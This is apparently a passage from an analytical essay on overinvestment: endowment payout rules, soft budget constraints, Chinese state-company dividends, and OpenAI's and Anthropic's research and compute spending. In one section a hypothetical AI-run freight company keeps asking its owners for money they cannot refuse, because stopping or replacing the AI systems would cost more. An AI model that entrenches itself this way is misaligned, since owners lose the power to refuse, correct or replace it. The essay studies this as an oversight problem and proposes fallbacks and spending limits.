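Rosen and Sappington (2016), in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*, dispute the main result. They studied more than 700 universities over the same years, used a different measure of unexpected gains and losses, and found that payouts responded equally to both. They object that Brown and colleagues treated the return itself as the shock, so an endowment that earned a guaranteed 3% every year would appear to have a positive shock every year. Comparing each return with the university's own average helps, but that average includes returns from later years, which nobody could have known at the time.

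This is a fair criticism, although whichever measure a researcher uses, few people foresaw the crash of 2008. The samples also differ, and presidents of large research universities may care more about the endowment than presidents of small colleges. Even if Rosen and Sappington are right, a university can adjust its payouts evenly and still have saved far too much. They don't claim that current payouts are best for universities or society.

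### A minimum payout and a tax

American law requires private foundations that mainly make grants to pay out a minimum share of their assets each year. Rosen and Sappington explain that Congress set the minimum at 6% in 1969 and changed it in 1981 to 5%, regardless of a foundation's income. Foundations that provide services themselves are exempt because they may need the money to pay their staff, and universities are exempt for the same reason.

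The rule limits how fast a foundation can accumulate money, but not how large it can get. A fund that earns 4.5% a year after inflation and pays out 5% shrinks by only half a percent a year, and takes about 140 years to halve. Trustees who want the foundation to last forever have little reason to pay out more than the minimum. Reasonable administrative costs of the charitable work also count toward the payout, so not all of it has to go to others. An AI-run foundation might therefore be able to count some of the compute it uses to choose grants.

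A payout rule can conflict with donors' wishes. Under a 1976 Canadian law, operating charities had to spend at least 80% of the tax-deductible gifts they received each year. The law initially applied even to gifts that donors wanted the charity to keep, but Canada later exempted those. Such an exemption respects donors' wishes, but it also gives a charity that wants to accumulate money a reason to ask for restricted gifts.

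Congress chose instead to tax the investment income of the richest private universities, originally at 1.4%. When Tait wrote in May 2025, there were proposals to raise the rate to as much as 21%. The law Congress passed that July set rates from 1.4% to 8%, depending on endowment per student. A university with $1 billion of taxable investment income owes $14 million at the lowest rate and $80 million at the highest.

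The endowment tax rate depends on a university's wealth per student, not on whether it hoards its income. If two universities have the same wealth per student and each earns $1 billion from investments, they owe the same tax even if one spends it all on scholarships and the other reinvests it all. A university with $20 billion and 5,000 students faces a higher rate than one with the same endowment and 20,000 students, although the smaller one may do more research.

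It is also unclear whether the tax will lead universities to save less. It lowers the return on saving, which gives them a reason to spend more now, but it also makes them poorer, so some may save more to rebuild their endowments. The new rates apply to financial years that began after 2025. Many universities start theirs in July, so in late November 2026 they had been under the new rates for only a few months, and it was too early to tell how the tax had changed their saving.

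Some rules limit spending instead. *Why Are University Endowments Large And Risky?* (2015) presents a model in which a legal limit of 7% a year on payouts makes little difference to universities that don't value their own teaching and research. The limit harms those that do, because they sometimes want to spend more than that.

In 1990, Hansmann thought it was too early to restrict endowments by law. He warned that universities might respond by putting up useless buildings or paying for obscure research, whereas money in shares and bonds at least finances productive businesses and remains available if the trustees later find a better use for it.

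## State-owned enterprises that cannot fail

A university with a large endowment can survive years of losses by spending its savings, but a state-owned company may survive them without savings because the government pays. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a *soft budget constraint*. A company has a soft budget constraint if it can expect someone else to cover the costs it can't, and a hard one if it must close when it can't cover them itself.

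Kornai developed the idea from the socialist economy of Hungary, most fully in his 1980 book *Economics of Shortage*. The economist Gérard Roland, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), explains that loss-making state companies in socialist economies never shut down. They therefore kept demanding more and barely reacted to prices, which led to shortages throughout the economy. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014), Kornai objected to limiting the term to bailouts of loss-making socialist companies.

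### Why a company that expects rescue keeps expanding

Suppose a state-owned steelmaker can build a furnace for $10 million. The furnace has a 30% chance of bringing in $25 million and a 70% chance of bringing in nothing, so on average it brings in $7.5 million, which is $2.5 million less than it costs. But if the government covers every loss, the steelmaker gains $15 million when the furnace succeeds and loses nothing when it fails, for an average gain of $4.5 million. A manager who cares only about the steelmaker's finances should build the furnace, even if he gets no raise and takes no pleasure in running a larger company.

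If the price of the furnace rises to $15 million, the average loss grows to $7.5 million, but the steelmaker still expects to gain 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million. It will want to buy the furnace, and more like it, at any price below $25 million. A company that bore its own losses would pay no more than $7.5 million.

In Jensen's theory, ambitious managers use surplus cash to expand a company. The steelmaker expands without either, and debt won't restrain it if lenders expect the government to repay them.

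### Why a bank pays to finish a bad project

Economists have mostly attributed rescues to political motives, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows that a lender interested only in profit may also rescue bad projects.

In their model, a manager asks a bank to fund a project. A good project takes one stage to finish and a poor one takes two. The manager knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after it has paid for the first stage.

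Suppose each stage costs $10 million and a good project returns $13 million. A poor project has returned nothing by the end of the first stage. If the bank pays for the second stage, the project will be worth either $15 million or nothing. The chance that it will be worth $15 million is 50%, or 80% if the bank supervises it closely, which costs the bank $1 million. With close supervision, finishing the project is worth 0.8 × $15 million − $1 million = $11 million to the bank.

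The project costs $20 million and is worth only $11 million when finished, so the bank should never have started it. But once the bank has spent the first $10 million, it does better by paying another $10 million to finish. The manager gains experience and reputation from a finished project, and her reputation suffers if the bank stops it.

| Project | Bank's gain or loss | Manager's gain or loss |
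|---|---|---|
| Good | +$3 million | +$2 million |
| Poor, stopped after one stage | −$10 million | −$1 million |
| Poor, finished | −$9 million | +$1 million |

A manager with a poor project would not propose it if she expected the bank to stop it. But she can predict that the bank will pay for the second stage, so she applies. If eight of ten proposals are good and two are poor, the bank earns 8 × $3 million − 2 × $9 million = $6 million. It would earn $24 million if it could deter the poor proposals.

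The bank could announce that it will never pay for a second stage, but managers would have no reason to believe it. It could threaten to punish managers who propose poor projects, but Dewatripont and Maskin point out that this threat is weak if the bank needs the same manager to finish the job. Or it could pay managers slightly over $1 million to admit that a project is poor and return the money unspent, but people with hopeless projects would then apply just to collect the fee.

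A lender that cares about everyone's welfare does even worse in this model. Suppose finishing a poor project were worth only $9.5 million to the bank. A profit-seeking bank would stop it, but a government that also counted the manager's $1 million gain would pay the $10 million to finish it. Counting the workers' jobs would make it still harder to refuse.

### How a second lender makes refusal credible

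Now suppose the first bank has no money left after the first stage, so a second bank would have to pay for the rest. The second bank can't see how closely the first has supervised the project. If it assumes close supervision, it will ask for $12.5 million on success, because an 80% chance of $12.5 million is worth $10 million.

That leaves the first bank with $2.5 million from a success. Close supervision raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, which is now worth 0.3 × $2.5 million = $0.75 million to the first bank, less than the $1 million that supervision costs. The first bank therefore won't supervise closely, and the second bank knows this. With a 50% chance of success, even a claim to the full $15 million is worth only $7.5 million, so the second bank refuses to lend. Managers expect the refusal and stop proposing poor projects, and the lenders earn $24 million on the good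 ones.

The refusal is credible because the second bank is poorly informed. If it could verify the supervision, it would lend the $10 million, and the first bank would gain 0.8 × $2.5 million − $1 million = $1 million from finishing the project, so managers would start proposing poor projects again. An AI-run company that keeps complete records of its work might therefore find new lenders more easily, which would weaken this check. Dewatripont and Maskin mention that splitting finance may still help because several creditors have more trouble agreeing to a rescue than one.

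How much money a lender has available matters more than its size. In Dewatripont and Maskin's terms, a central government is "too liquid" because it can print money to refinance projects.

Splitting finance can also deter good long-term projects. Suppose a good manager could choose a two-stage project that costs $20 million and returns $30 million. If she doubts that anyone will fund the second stage, she will choose the one-stage project, which gains $3 million instead of $10 million. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this may help explain why British and American companies, which relied less on banks than German and Japanese ones, seemed more focused on short-term returns.

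### State-owned companies in China

China has many state-owned and private companies, so researchers can compare the two. Guariglia and Yang applied Richardson's method to listed Chinese companies and found that those controlled by local governments were more likely to overinvest than private companies or those controlled by the central government. Private companies had more trouble raising money. Guariglia and Yang attribute this partly to the large state-owned banks, which had many bad loans and had to support unprofitable state companies.

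Kornai's account predicts easy credit for unprofitable companies. But a company certain of rescue should invest heavily whether or not it has cash, so the link between cash and overinvestment at companies controlled by local governments fits Jensen's theory better. That link weakened after a 2005 reform changed the rules on non-tradable shares. The reform may have led shareholders to supervise managers more closely, but it gave no one an obvious reason to stop expecting rescues. Chinese state companies probably have both problems, and a regression on cash flow can detect only the one Jensen describes.

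### Making state companies pay dividends

*Capital budget for State-owned enterprises sought in 2007* (Xin, 2007) reports that Chinese state companies performed poorly in the early 1990s and that the government let most of them keep their profits to help them develop. By 2003, the profits of state companies outside finance had reached 759 billion yuan, equal to more than 30% of government revenue. In September 2007, the government announced that companies owned by the central government would start paying dividends, which observers expected to restrain investment (Dawn, *China to get dividends from state firms*, 2007).

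Under the rule that followed in December, companies in tobacco, oil, power, telecommunications and coal had to pay 10% of their after-tax profits, and those in more competitive industries such as steel and construction had to pay 5%. The government put off a decision on defense companies and former research institutes for three years (Li 2007, *Finance ministry clarifies SOE profit distribution*).

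It has raised the rates several times since. Wang (2026), in *SOEs to share more after-tax profits with govt*, reports that in 2014 the tobacco company paid 25% and oil and power companies paid 20%. All now pay 35%, while companies in competitive industries pay 30%. Central state companies handed over 375 billion yuan ($54.3 billion) in profits in 2025, nearly 79% more than the year before.

A higher dividend doesn't help much if the government gives the money back. *国有资本收益、利润转移与国企利润* (Guo and Li, 2020), a study of China's dividend rule, describes how most of the early payments returned to state companies as new capital, subsidies and help with restructuring. This gave each company a reason to report less profit and ask for a larger share of the returned money. Some companies also paid less than the rule required. In 2012, the two largest oil companies paid about 10% of their profits instead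 of the official 15%.

Guo and Li compared listed companies subject to the rule with others from 2003 to 2009. They estimate that the rule lowered return on equity (profit divided by the owners' equity) by about 2 percentage points at companies in the 10% group, a large drop given the average return of 6.9%. The dividend can't explain the fall, because return on equity is calculated from profit before any payout. Guo and Li believe that managers moved profits elsewhere to avoid handing them over.

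The financial crisis of 2008 is an obvious alternative explanation, although the result held when they left out exporters. Their direct evidence that managers hid profits is less convincing, because it relies on a measure that rises both when production costs are unusually high and when selling and administrative costs are unusually low. Low administrative costs increase reported profit, so we wouldn't expect them in a company that is trying to hide profit.

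More of the money now leaves the state companies. China's central government moved 240 billion yuan from its state capital budget (the account that receives the dividends) to general spending in 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance's annual budget report, *关于2025年中央和地方预算执行情况与2026年中央和地方预算草案的报告* (2026). That was about 60% of the money available. The government spent another 130 billion yuan directly from the account and planned to spend 148 billion in 2026, with more going to central state companies as new capital.

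Central government revenue from state capital rose 84.8% to 122 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2026, according to Caixin's *China’s State Capital Budget Revenue Jumps 40% as SOE Remittances Rise* (2026). Much of the increase probably reflects timing, because the government raised the rates partway through 2025 and the ministry expected revenue for all of 2026 to fall by 4.8%.

Trivium China's *SOE investment squeezed by higher profit remittance* (2026) says that higher profit payments to the state are undermining investment growth at state companies. Whether that is good for the Chinese public depends on which projects the companies have dropped. Even if they dropped the worst ones, a dividend rule would still address only surplus cash. A company that loses money has no profits to hand over and can still expect a rescue.

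### Losses that serve the public

Some state investment is worthwhile even if it loses money. Suppose a state-owned railway spends $1 billion on a new line, and the future fares have a present value of $0.7 billion. The line also brings other people benefits worth $0.5 billion today through cleaner air and less crowded roads. Its net present value is −$0.3 billion for the railway but +$0.2 billion for society as a whole. Any measure based on profit would classify the line as overinvestment.

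China's dividend rates partly allow for this. The national railway and the post office pay 20%, and banks that exist to carry out government policy pay nothing. Wang (2026), in *SOEs return more profits to State*, quotes the economist Li Yan as saying that companies serving public welfare often pay less, or temporarily nothing, to encourage long-term investment. These lower rates show that the government thinks such companies have public duties, but they don't show that the companies' investments are worth the money. A company might also get a low rate because it is well connected.

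But every loss-making company can claim to serve the public. The government can limit such claims by estimating the benefits before construction starts and paying for them openly. If it gives the railway $0.3 billion for the line and no more, the railway can't use cleaner air to justify later losses.

### Signs that an organization expects rescue

One sign that an organization cannot fail is repeated refinancing. Supervisors can count how often a project has received money beyond its original budget, and check whether the forecast improved or worsened each time. A research program that receives money in planned stages after meeting its targets is different from a factory that keeps receiving money despite missing every target.

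Another sign is investment that doesn't respond to returns. If the expected return on new furnaces falls from 12% to 3%, a steelmaker with a hard budget constraint should build fewer. A steelmaker that keeps building at the same rate may expect someone else to bear the loss, or it may have a public duty to keep producing steel. Comparing it with similar companies won't help if they all expect rescue too.

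A lack of closures is harder to interpret. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, managers don't propose poor projects when finance is split, so no projects are stopped. An organization with no closures may therefore be choosing its projects well. The warning sign is a group of units that lose money year after year and all stay open. If loss-making units normally have a 10% chance of closing each year, and their fates are independent, the chance that 20 of them all survive is about 12% over one year and about one in 38,000 over five.

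### When owners cannot afford to stop an AI-run organization

An AI-run organization, even a privately owned one, has a soft budget constraint if stopping it would cost its principals more than paying for its next mistake. Suppose the freight company is halfway through replacing its routing software when the new software turns out to be no better than the old. The AI systems ask for another $2 million to finish it. Stopping now would cost $5 million in lost business while the company restores the old software, so the owners pay. If the systems ask for the same amount twice more, each request is still cheaper than stopping, and the owners end up paying $6 million to avoid a $5 million loss.

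The owners also can't credibly threaten to replace the AI systems if only those systems can finish the work. The bank has the same problem with the manager it needs. The owners' position is likely to get worse as the company dismisses its human dispatchers and closes its accounts with other software suppliers, even if each decision saves money.

Owners can credibly refuse a request for more money if they keep an alternative ready. If they had paid $0.5 million to keep the old software working, stopping might have cost only $1 million, and they could have turned down the first request. They could also limit how much money the AI systems can draw on without new approval, since a company with $10 million in cash would find it as hard to refuse as a bank that has money for the second stage.

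Before a crisis, owners can measure how much they depend on the AI systems by running one depot without them for a week. If deliveries fall by 5%, the owners can probably refuse the systems' next request without serious harm. If the depot can't operate at all, they should assume that the systems' budget has no real limit, whatever figure they have approved.

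## OpenAI's 2025 accounts: why building one's own AI systems does not appear as investment

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, loses billions of dollars a year, and private investors cover its losses. Its largest cost is research on its own AI systems. Its accounts are a poor guide to how much it invests in itself, because American accounting rules treat most research as a running cost rather than an investment.

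### The leaked figures

OpenAI is privately owned and does not publish its accounts. In June 2026, days after OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, the independent journalist Ed Zitron published its audited figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* reports that the Financial Times independently verified the figures and that people familiar with the matter confirmed them to the newspaper. OpenAI declined to comment, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Spent $34 Billion in 2025 Against $13 Billion in Revenue* (2026).

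| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue (mainly running the models for customers) | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Research cost more than the company's revenue in both years. Without this spending, the operating loss would have been $0.97 billion in 2024 and $1.74 billion in 2025. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of the 2025 research spending, which Zitron believes was most likely the cost of training models.

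Many headlines used a larger figure, a net loss of about $38.5 billion. Most of the difference came from a non-cash accounting charge. OpenAI's investors had held rights that could convert into shares, and accounting rules treated those rights as a debt that grew as the company became more valuable. The Financial Times calculated a loss of about $8 billion without non-cash items, which TechSpot considers a better reflection of the underlying business. But that figure leaves out the computing that OpenAI paid for with credits from Microsoft. This computing does the same work as computing bought with cash, so the operating loss is more useful for measuring what OpenAI put into its own systems.

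### Why a trained model rarely becomes an asset

If a company buys $10 billion of servers that will last five years, its accountants record an asset and charge about $2 billion a year against profit. If it instead spends $10 billion on renting servers and paying researchers to build a model, they usually charge the full $10 billion at once, so the model does not appear as an asset on the balance sheet even if the company uses it for years.

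The accounting firm Crowe points out that the United States has no accounting standard specifically for AI, so how companies account for it depends on what the software is for. Companies must *expense* research, which means charging the whole cost against profit immediately. Embark, an accounting consultancy, notes that this applies however large the sum. Even equipment bought for a research project is expensed immediately unless it has another future use, according to KPMG's *Research and development* (2025).

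Software that a company intends to sell follows a different rule. According to EisnerAmper, the company expenses development costs until the product is technologically feasible, and only then can it *capitalize* further costs (record them as an asset). Embark says that in practice many companies reach that point only when they have a working model, after they have spent most of the money.

The rule for software that a company runs itself, which usually covers services that customers use online, allows more costs to be capitalized. Deloitte explains that the company must capitalize development costs once the preliminary stage of the project is over. Some of the cost of training a model could qualify. The accounting firm CBIZ says that training data bought during the development stage could qualify too, but not data needed only to maintain the software's existing functions. Anything OpenAI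 capitalized this way would be in addition to the $19.18 billion it recorded as an expense.

Expensing research makes sense because much of it fails, and because managers who could choose which projects to call assets could also choose how much profit to report. Oddly, though, a rival that bought OpenAI would have to record the models as assets at their estimated value, even though they had never appeared in OpenAI's accounts.

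The international rule, International Accounting Standard 38, separates research from development. A company expenses research, but must capitalize development once it can show that the project is technically feasible, that it intends and is able to finish it and use or sell the result, that it has the resources to do so, that the result will probably bring in money, and that it can measure the cost reliably. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and meets these conditions after $600 million has been spent. The company expenses that $600 million and records the other $400 million as an asset. It can't capitalize the earlier spending even if the model later succeeds.

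The international rule would show more of an AI developer's investment, but two developers that spent the same amount could still report very different assets, because managers hold most of the evidence about whether an unfinished model meets the rule's conditions. A loyal manager and an empire-builder might both argue that a project meets them late.

### Recent changes in the American rules

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the American rules, changed its rule on internal-use software in September 2025. Companies had found it hard to tell the stages of a project apart, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *FASB Issues Standard to Improve Internal-Use Software Guidance*. Under the new rule, a company capitalizes costs once managers have committed the money and the company will probably finish and use the software, provided no significant uncertainty remains about its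 development (RSM, 2025). The change takes effect for financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier (EY, 2025).

This probably won't put many frontier models on balance sheets. A developer trying to build a model more capable than any existing one will find it hard to claim that no significant uncertainty remains. An AI-run haulier that adapts a proven model to its own routes could make that claim more easily, so the accounts may show investment in routine software better than investment in ambitious research.

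Another change requires listed companies to show, in the notes to their accounts, how much of each major expense line went on items such as employees' pay, depreciation and amortization. It applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026. OpenAI aims to go public in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so the rule could soon apply to it.

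The breakdown would separate researchers' pay from other research costs, but it would not have to list rented computing separately. A company may put that computing in a remainder that it only has to describe in words. The rule also does not require a company to say whether it used the computing for its next model or for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's prospectus gives some of this information.

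### A company that rents almost everything

OpenAI owns little of the equipment it uses. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $46 million on equipment and other capital items, about 1% of what it had spent on research in an average quarter of 2025. At the end of March it had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. The 2026 figures come from financial statements that The Information reviewed, as relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*.

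The company also had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly long-term deals to rent computing power, that did not count as debt. The financial news service IFR quotes OpenAI describing its approach as "keeping the balance sheet light, partnering rather than owning". OpenAI may have chosen to rent for ordinary reasons, such as being able to change suppliers as chips improve, rather than to make its accounts look better.

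The commitments are better evidence of OpenAI's plans than its equipment is. They equal almost 35 years of research spending at the 2025 rate, though some of the computing will serve customers. They also restrict the owners' choices, because owners who review spending only when an invoice arrives may find that they agreed to it years earlier and that cancelling would cost more than paying.

### Treating research as investment

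Economists have a standard way to put research back on the balance sheet. Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel used it in 2009 to estimate how much intangible investment official statistics on the American economy had missed. Ryan Peters and Lucian Taylor applied it to individual companies in 2017. They added up each company's past research spending and reduced the total each year as older research lost its value:

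Stock this year = (1 − δ) × stock last year + research spending this year

Here δ is the yearly depreciation rate. The corrected profit is the reported profit plus the year's research spending, minus the year's depreciation, which is δ times last year's stock.

With a depreciation rate of 30%, and ignoring research before 2024, OpenAI's figures give a research stock of $7.81 billion at the end of 2024. During 2025, depreciation reduces the stock by $2.34 billion and new research adds $19.18 billion.

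- Stock at the end of 2025: 0.7 × $7.81 billion + $19.18 billion = $24.65 billion
- Operating loss in 2025: $20.92 billion − $19.18 billion + $2.34 billion = $4.08 billion

OpenAI had just over $50 billion of recorded assets at the end of 2025, almost half of it cash. Adding the research stock gives these results:

| 2025, $ billion | As reported | 30% depreciation | 60% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
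| Research cost charged against profit | 19.18 | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| Operating loss | 20.92 | 4.08 | 6.43 |
| Research stock at year-end | 0 | 24.65 | 22.30 |
| Total assets at year-end | about 50 | about 75 | about 72 |

Doubling the depreciation rate makes little difference because most of the stock is 2025 research, which the formula leaves at full value until 2026. The rate matters much more if research starts to lose value in the year a company pays for it. Charging a full year's depreciation in that first year raises the 2025 loss to $9.1 billion and cuts the stock to $17.3 billion at the 30% rate. At the 60% rate, the loss is $15.1 billion and the stock is $8.9 billion.

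Ignoring earlier research makes both the stock and the depreciation too small. If OpenAI had a research stock of $5 billion at the end of 2023, including it at 30% annual depreciation would add about $2.5 billion to the 2025 stock and about $1 billion to that year's loss.

The smaller loss also depends on research spending continuing to grow. If OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research every year, depreciation would eventually reach $19.18 billion too, and the correction would no longer change its profit. The stock of research would still be large, at about $64 billion with 30% depreciation and $32 billion with 60%. A company's reported loss can therefore be accurate even when its balance sheet leaves out a large investment in itself.

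### How fast a model loses its value

Nobody knows the right depreciation rate for an AI model. Peters and Taylor used official estimates for research in different industries, mostly between 10% and 40% a year, but those estimates predate today's AI developers. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) claims that leads on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) have a half-life of 6 to 12 months. If a model's value fell that fast, it would drop by 50% to 75% each year. A depreciation rate of 60% a year implies a half-life of about nine months, and a rate of 30% implies almost two years.

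A model can remain valuable after it loses its lead, though. Customers may stay because switching is inconvenient, and the developer can reuse its data, software and experience in the next model. But the value can also disappear very quickly if a competitor releases a better, cheaper model, and a constant percentage describes neither case well.

The stock also measures what the research cost, whether or not it worked. OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, in 2026, but the calculation still counts what the company spent developing Sora as an asset. For the freight company, compute that cost $6 million but is worth only $5 million would enter the stock at $6 million. The correction helps owners see how much an organization put into itself, but they still need an estimate of the returns to know whether it wasted the money.

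### What happens to the earlier tests

Suppose an AI-run haulier has $10 million left each year after its running costs and spends all of it on researchers and rented computing to improve its planning systems. It starts with $50 million of assets and replaces its trucks as they wear out. After five years, it has never reported a profit, its assets have not grown, and the only equipment it has bought is replacement trucks. If the research depreciates by 30% a year, the haulier has a research stock of $27.7 million, equal to more than half the assets on its balance sheet. Even at 60% a year, the stock is $16.5 million.

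The haulier would pass many of the tests in the earlier cases. Its asset growth would place it among the slow growers in Cooper, Gulen and Schill's ranking. A rule like China's, which takes a share of after-tax profit, would collect nothing. The haulier has no retained earnings, so Buffett's test would have nothing to measure, even though the owners gave up $50 million over the five years.

Asset growth can also mislead in the other direction. If OpenAI raises $10 billion from investors in December, its assets grow by $10 billion before it has invested any of the money. When it spends the money on research in January, its assets shrink by the same amount, even though that spending is an investment.

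Richardson's method works better because it counts research as investment. OpenAI's research spending in 2025 equaled about 38% of its year-end assets, whereas the average company in his sample invested 13.1% of its assets, including equipment and acquisitions. But Richardson estimated maintenance from recorded depreciation, and companies record no depreciation on research they expense. His method would therefore treat all $19.18 billion of OpenAI's research spending as growth, although at a 60% depreciation rate the company needed $4.69 billion of it to replace the value its older research had lost.

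Counting research as an asset also changes Tobin's q. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in early 2026, excluding the $122 billion they were adding. Dividing that value by the $50 billion of recorded assets gives a q of about 15, and including the research stock lowers it to about 10. Peters and Taylor found that this broader q explained companies' investment better than the standard q. They also counted 30% of selling and administrative costs as investment, which would add less than $3 billion to the assets counted for OpenAI. Either version of q suggests that OpenAI should expand, but both depend on investors being right about its future.

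### Losses that investors agreed to pay for

People run OpenAI, and its investors know that it plans to lose money. In the summer of 2025, it showed them projections of an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and meaningful profits by 2030, according to documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal (Smith, 2025). They have continued to invest, and in November 2026 OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, a Russian news report.

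So the company's research spending is not evidence that its managers have defied its investors or used their money for empire-building. Unlike oil companies with surplus cash from old fields, it has no surplus that managers could spend without asking anyone. Recent results also give some support for the spending. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its level a year earlier, although the adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

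Investors' consent is weaker evidence that the spending is worthwhile. The shale producers' lenders also knew what they were paying for, and they shared the managers' optimism. Microsoft has a further reason to approve, because it is a major investor in OpenAI and also a supplier that received $17.2 billion from it in 2025. If the extra computing earns OpenAI less than it costs, Microsoft loses part of its investment but still gets paid for the computing. Investors who sell nothing to OpenAI would be a better check on its spending.

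## Anthropic's prospectus: how much computing goes into building the next models

OpenAI's accounts show what it spent on research, but not how it divided its computing between serving customers and building new models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave more detail in the prospectus it published in October 2026 for its stock market listing. We can use those figures to estimate the company's *self-development share*, the fraction of compute or spending that an organization devotes to improving its own AI systems.

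### What Anthropic filed and what others estimated

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The prospectus also gives the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of revenue and an allowance for free users from the total to estimate what was left.

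| $ billion | Basis | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | Filed | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Cost of revenue | Filed | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude | Estimate, upper limit | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use | Estimate, lower limit | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Training, research and internal use as a share of all compute | Calculated from the estimate | about 52% | 66% |

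The $5.93 billion is a lower limit because free access may have cost less than $0.64 billion, and the cost of revenue may include things other than computing. But it covers all internal use of Claude, and staff don't use Claude only to build new models. A stricter measure would be

Self-development share = (training + research + a × internal use) ÷ all compute

The variable a is the part of internal use that helps improve the company's AI. Suppose internal use cost $1.5 billion and 40% of it went toward new models. The share would then be (4.43 + 0.6) ÷ 8.95 = 56%. So 66% may be too high for self-development, even though it is a lower limit for the wider category.

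*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic added unaudited third-quarter results in an amended prospectus on 2 November. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in those three months, more than in the previous six months, according to *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (The Tribune, 2026). News coverage does not divide this total between customers and research, so the 66% covers only the first half of the year.

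### Compute or total spending

Anthropic's operating costs, including sales and salaries, rose from about $3.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to about $17.0 billion in the first half of 2026. Computing for training, research and internal use rose from about 52% to 66% of all compute, but fell slightly from 37% to 35% of operating costs because other costs grew even faster. Fees to partners, including the cloud companies that resell Claude, rose by $2.7 billion, for example.

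Neither version counts researchers' pay. A full measure of spending on self-development would include it, and would therefore be higher than 35%.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, made an earlier estimate for the whole of 2025 from press reports. It put Anthropic's research computing at $4.1 billion, computing for customers at $2.7 billion and total expenses at $9.7 billion. On these figures, research computing made up 60% of spending on computing and 42% of all spending. Combining them with the first-half estimate puts research's share of computing at about 65% in the second half of 2025. Most of the increase may therefore have happened during 2025, though the two sources don't define research computing exactly the same way.

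### OpenAI's share fell while its research grew

OpenAI's research share, by contrast, seems to have fallen. Epoch AI estimated that about $5 billion, or 71%, of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 went to research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the split at roughly even in 2025.

But OpenAI had far more computing power by then. Epoch AI estimates that its capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. If we apply the spending shares to those totals, research used the equivalent of about 276,000 chips in 2024 and 850,000 in 2025, so the amount tripled even though the share fell by almost a third.

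Whether the share or the amount matters more depends on what the principal is worried about. Owners who want most of the company's computing to serve customers should be pleased that the share fell, but a government worried about how quickly AI systems are becoming more capable should look at the amount.

The even split is also uncertain. According to the leaked accounts, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion (62%) was for research. Those payments may have covered more than computing, and OpenAI had other suppliers, so this figure isn't clearly better than Epoch AI's. The two figures differ enough that a ten-point change between estimates from different sources is weak evidence of a real change.

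### Why a high share does not show disloyalty

The next model is Anthropic's product, whereas a haulage company's planning software is a means of moving freight. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A company with that purpose can be expected to spend heavily on developing AI, but the 66% doesn't separate work that made the models safer from work that made them more capable.

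Investors also knew about the spending when they bought shares. Anthropic's prospectus had made the costs public weeks before the November listing, which raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI's investors had likewise seen projections of large losses.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to build better AI. He adds that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The claim may well be true, but a self-serving agent would make it too, so owners should ask for evidence.

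Some evidence suggests that the spending has paid off. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, including research computing, rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. On the amended figures, it fell to about $1.72 in the third quarter. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice that quarter, which costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the research had become less useful.

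It is less clear who could stop the spending. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect and remove most of the directors. A company owned by the founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to shareholders, but no right to profits. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and rent computing to it, so they have the same conflict of interest as Microsoft has at OpenAI. Most of the new shareholders don't have this conflict, but they can't outvote the founders.

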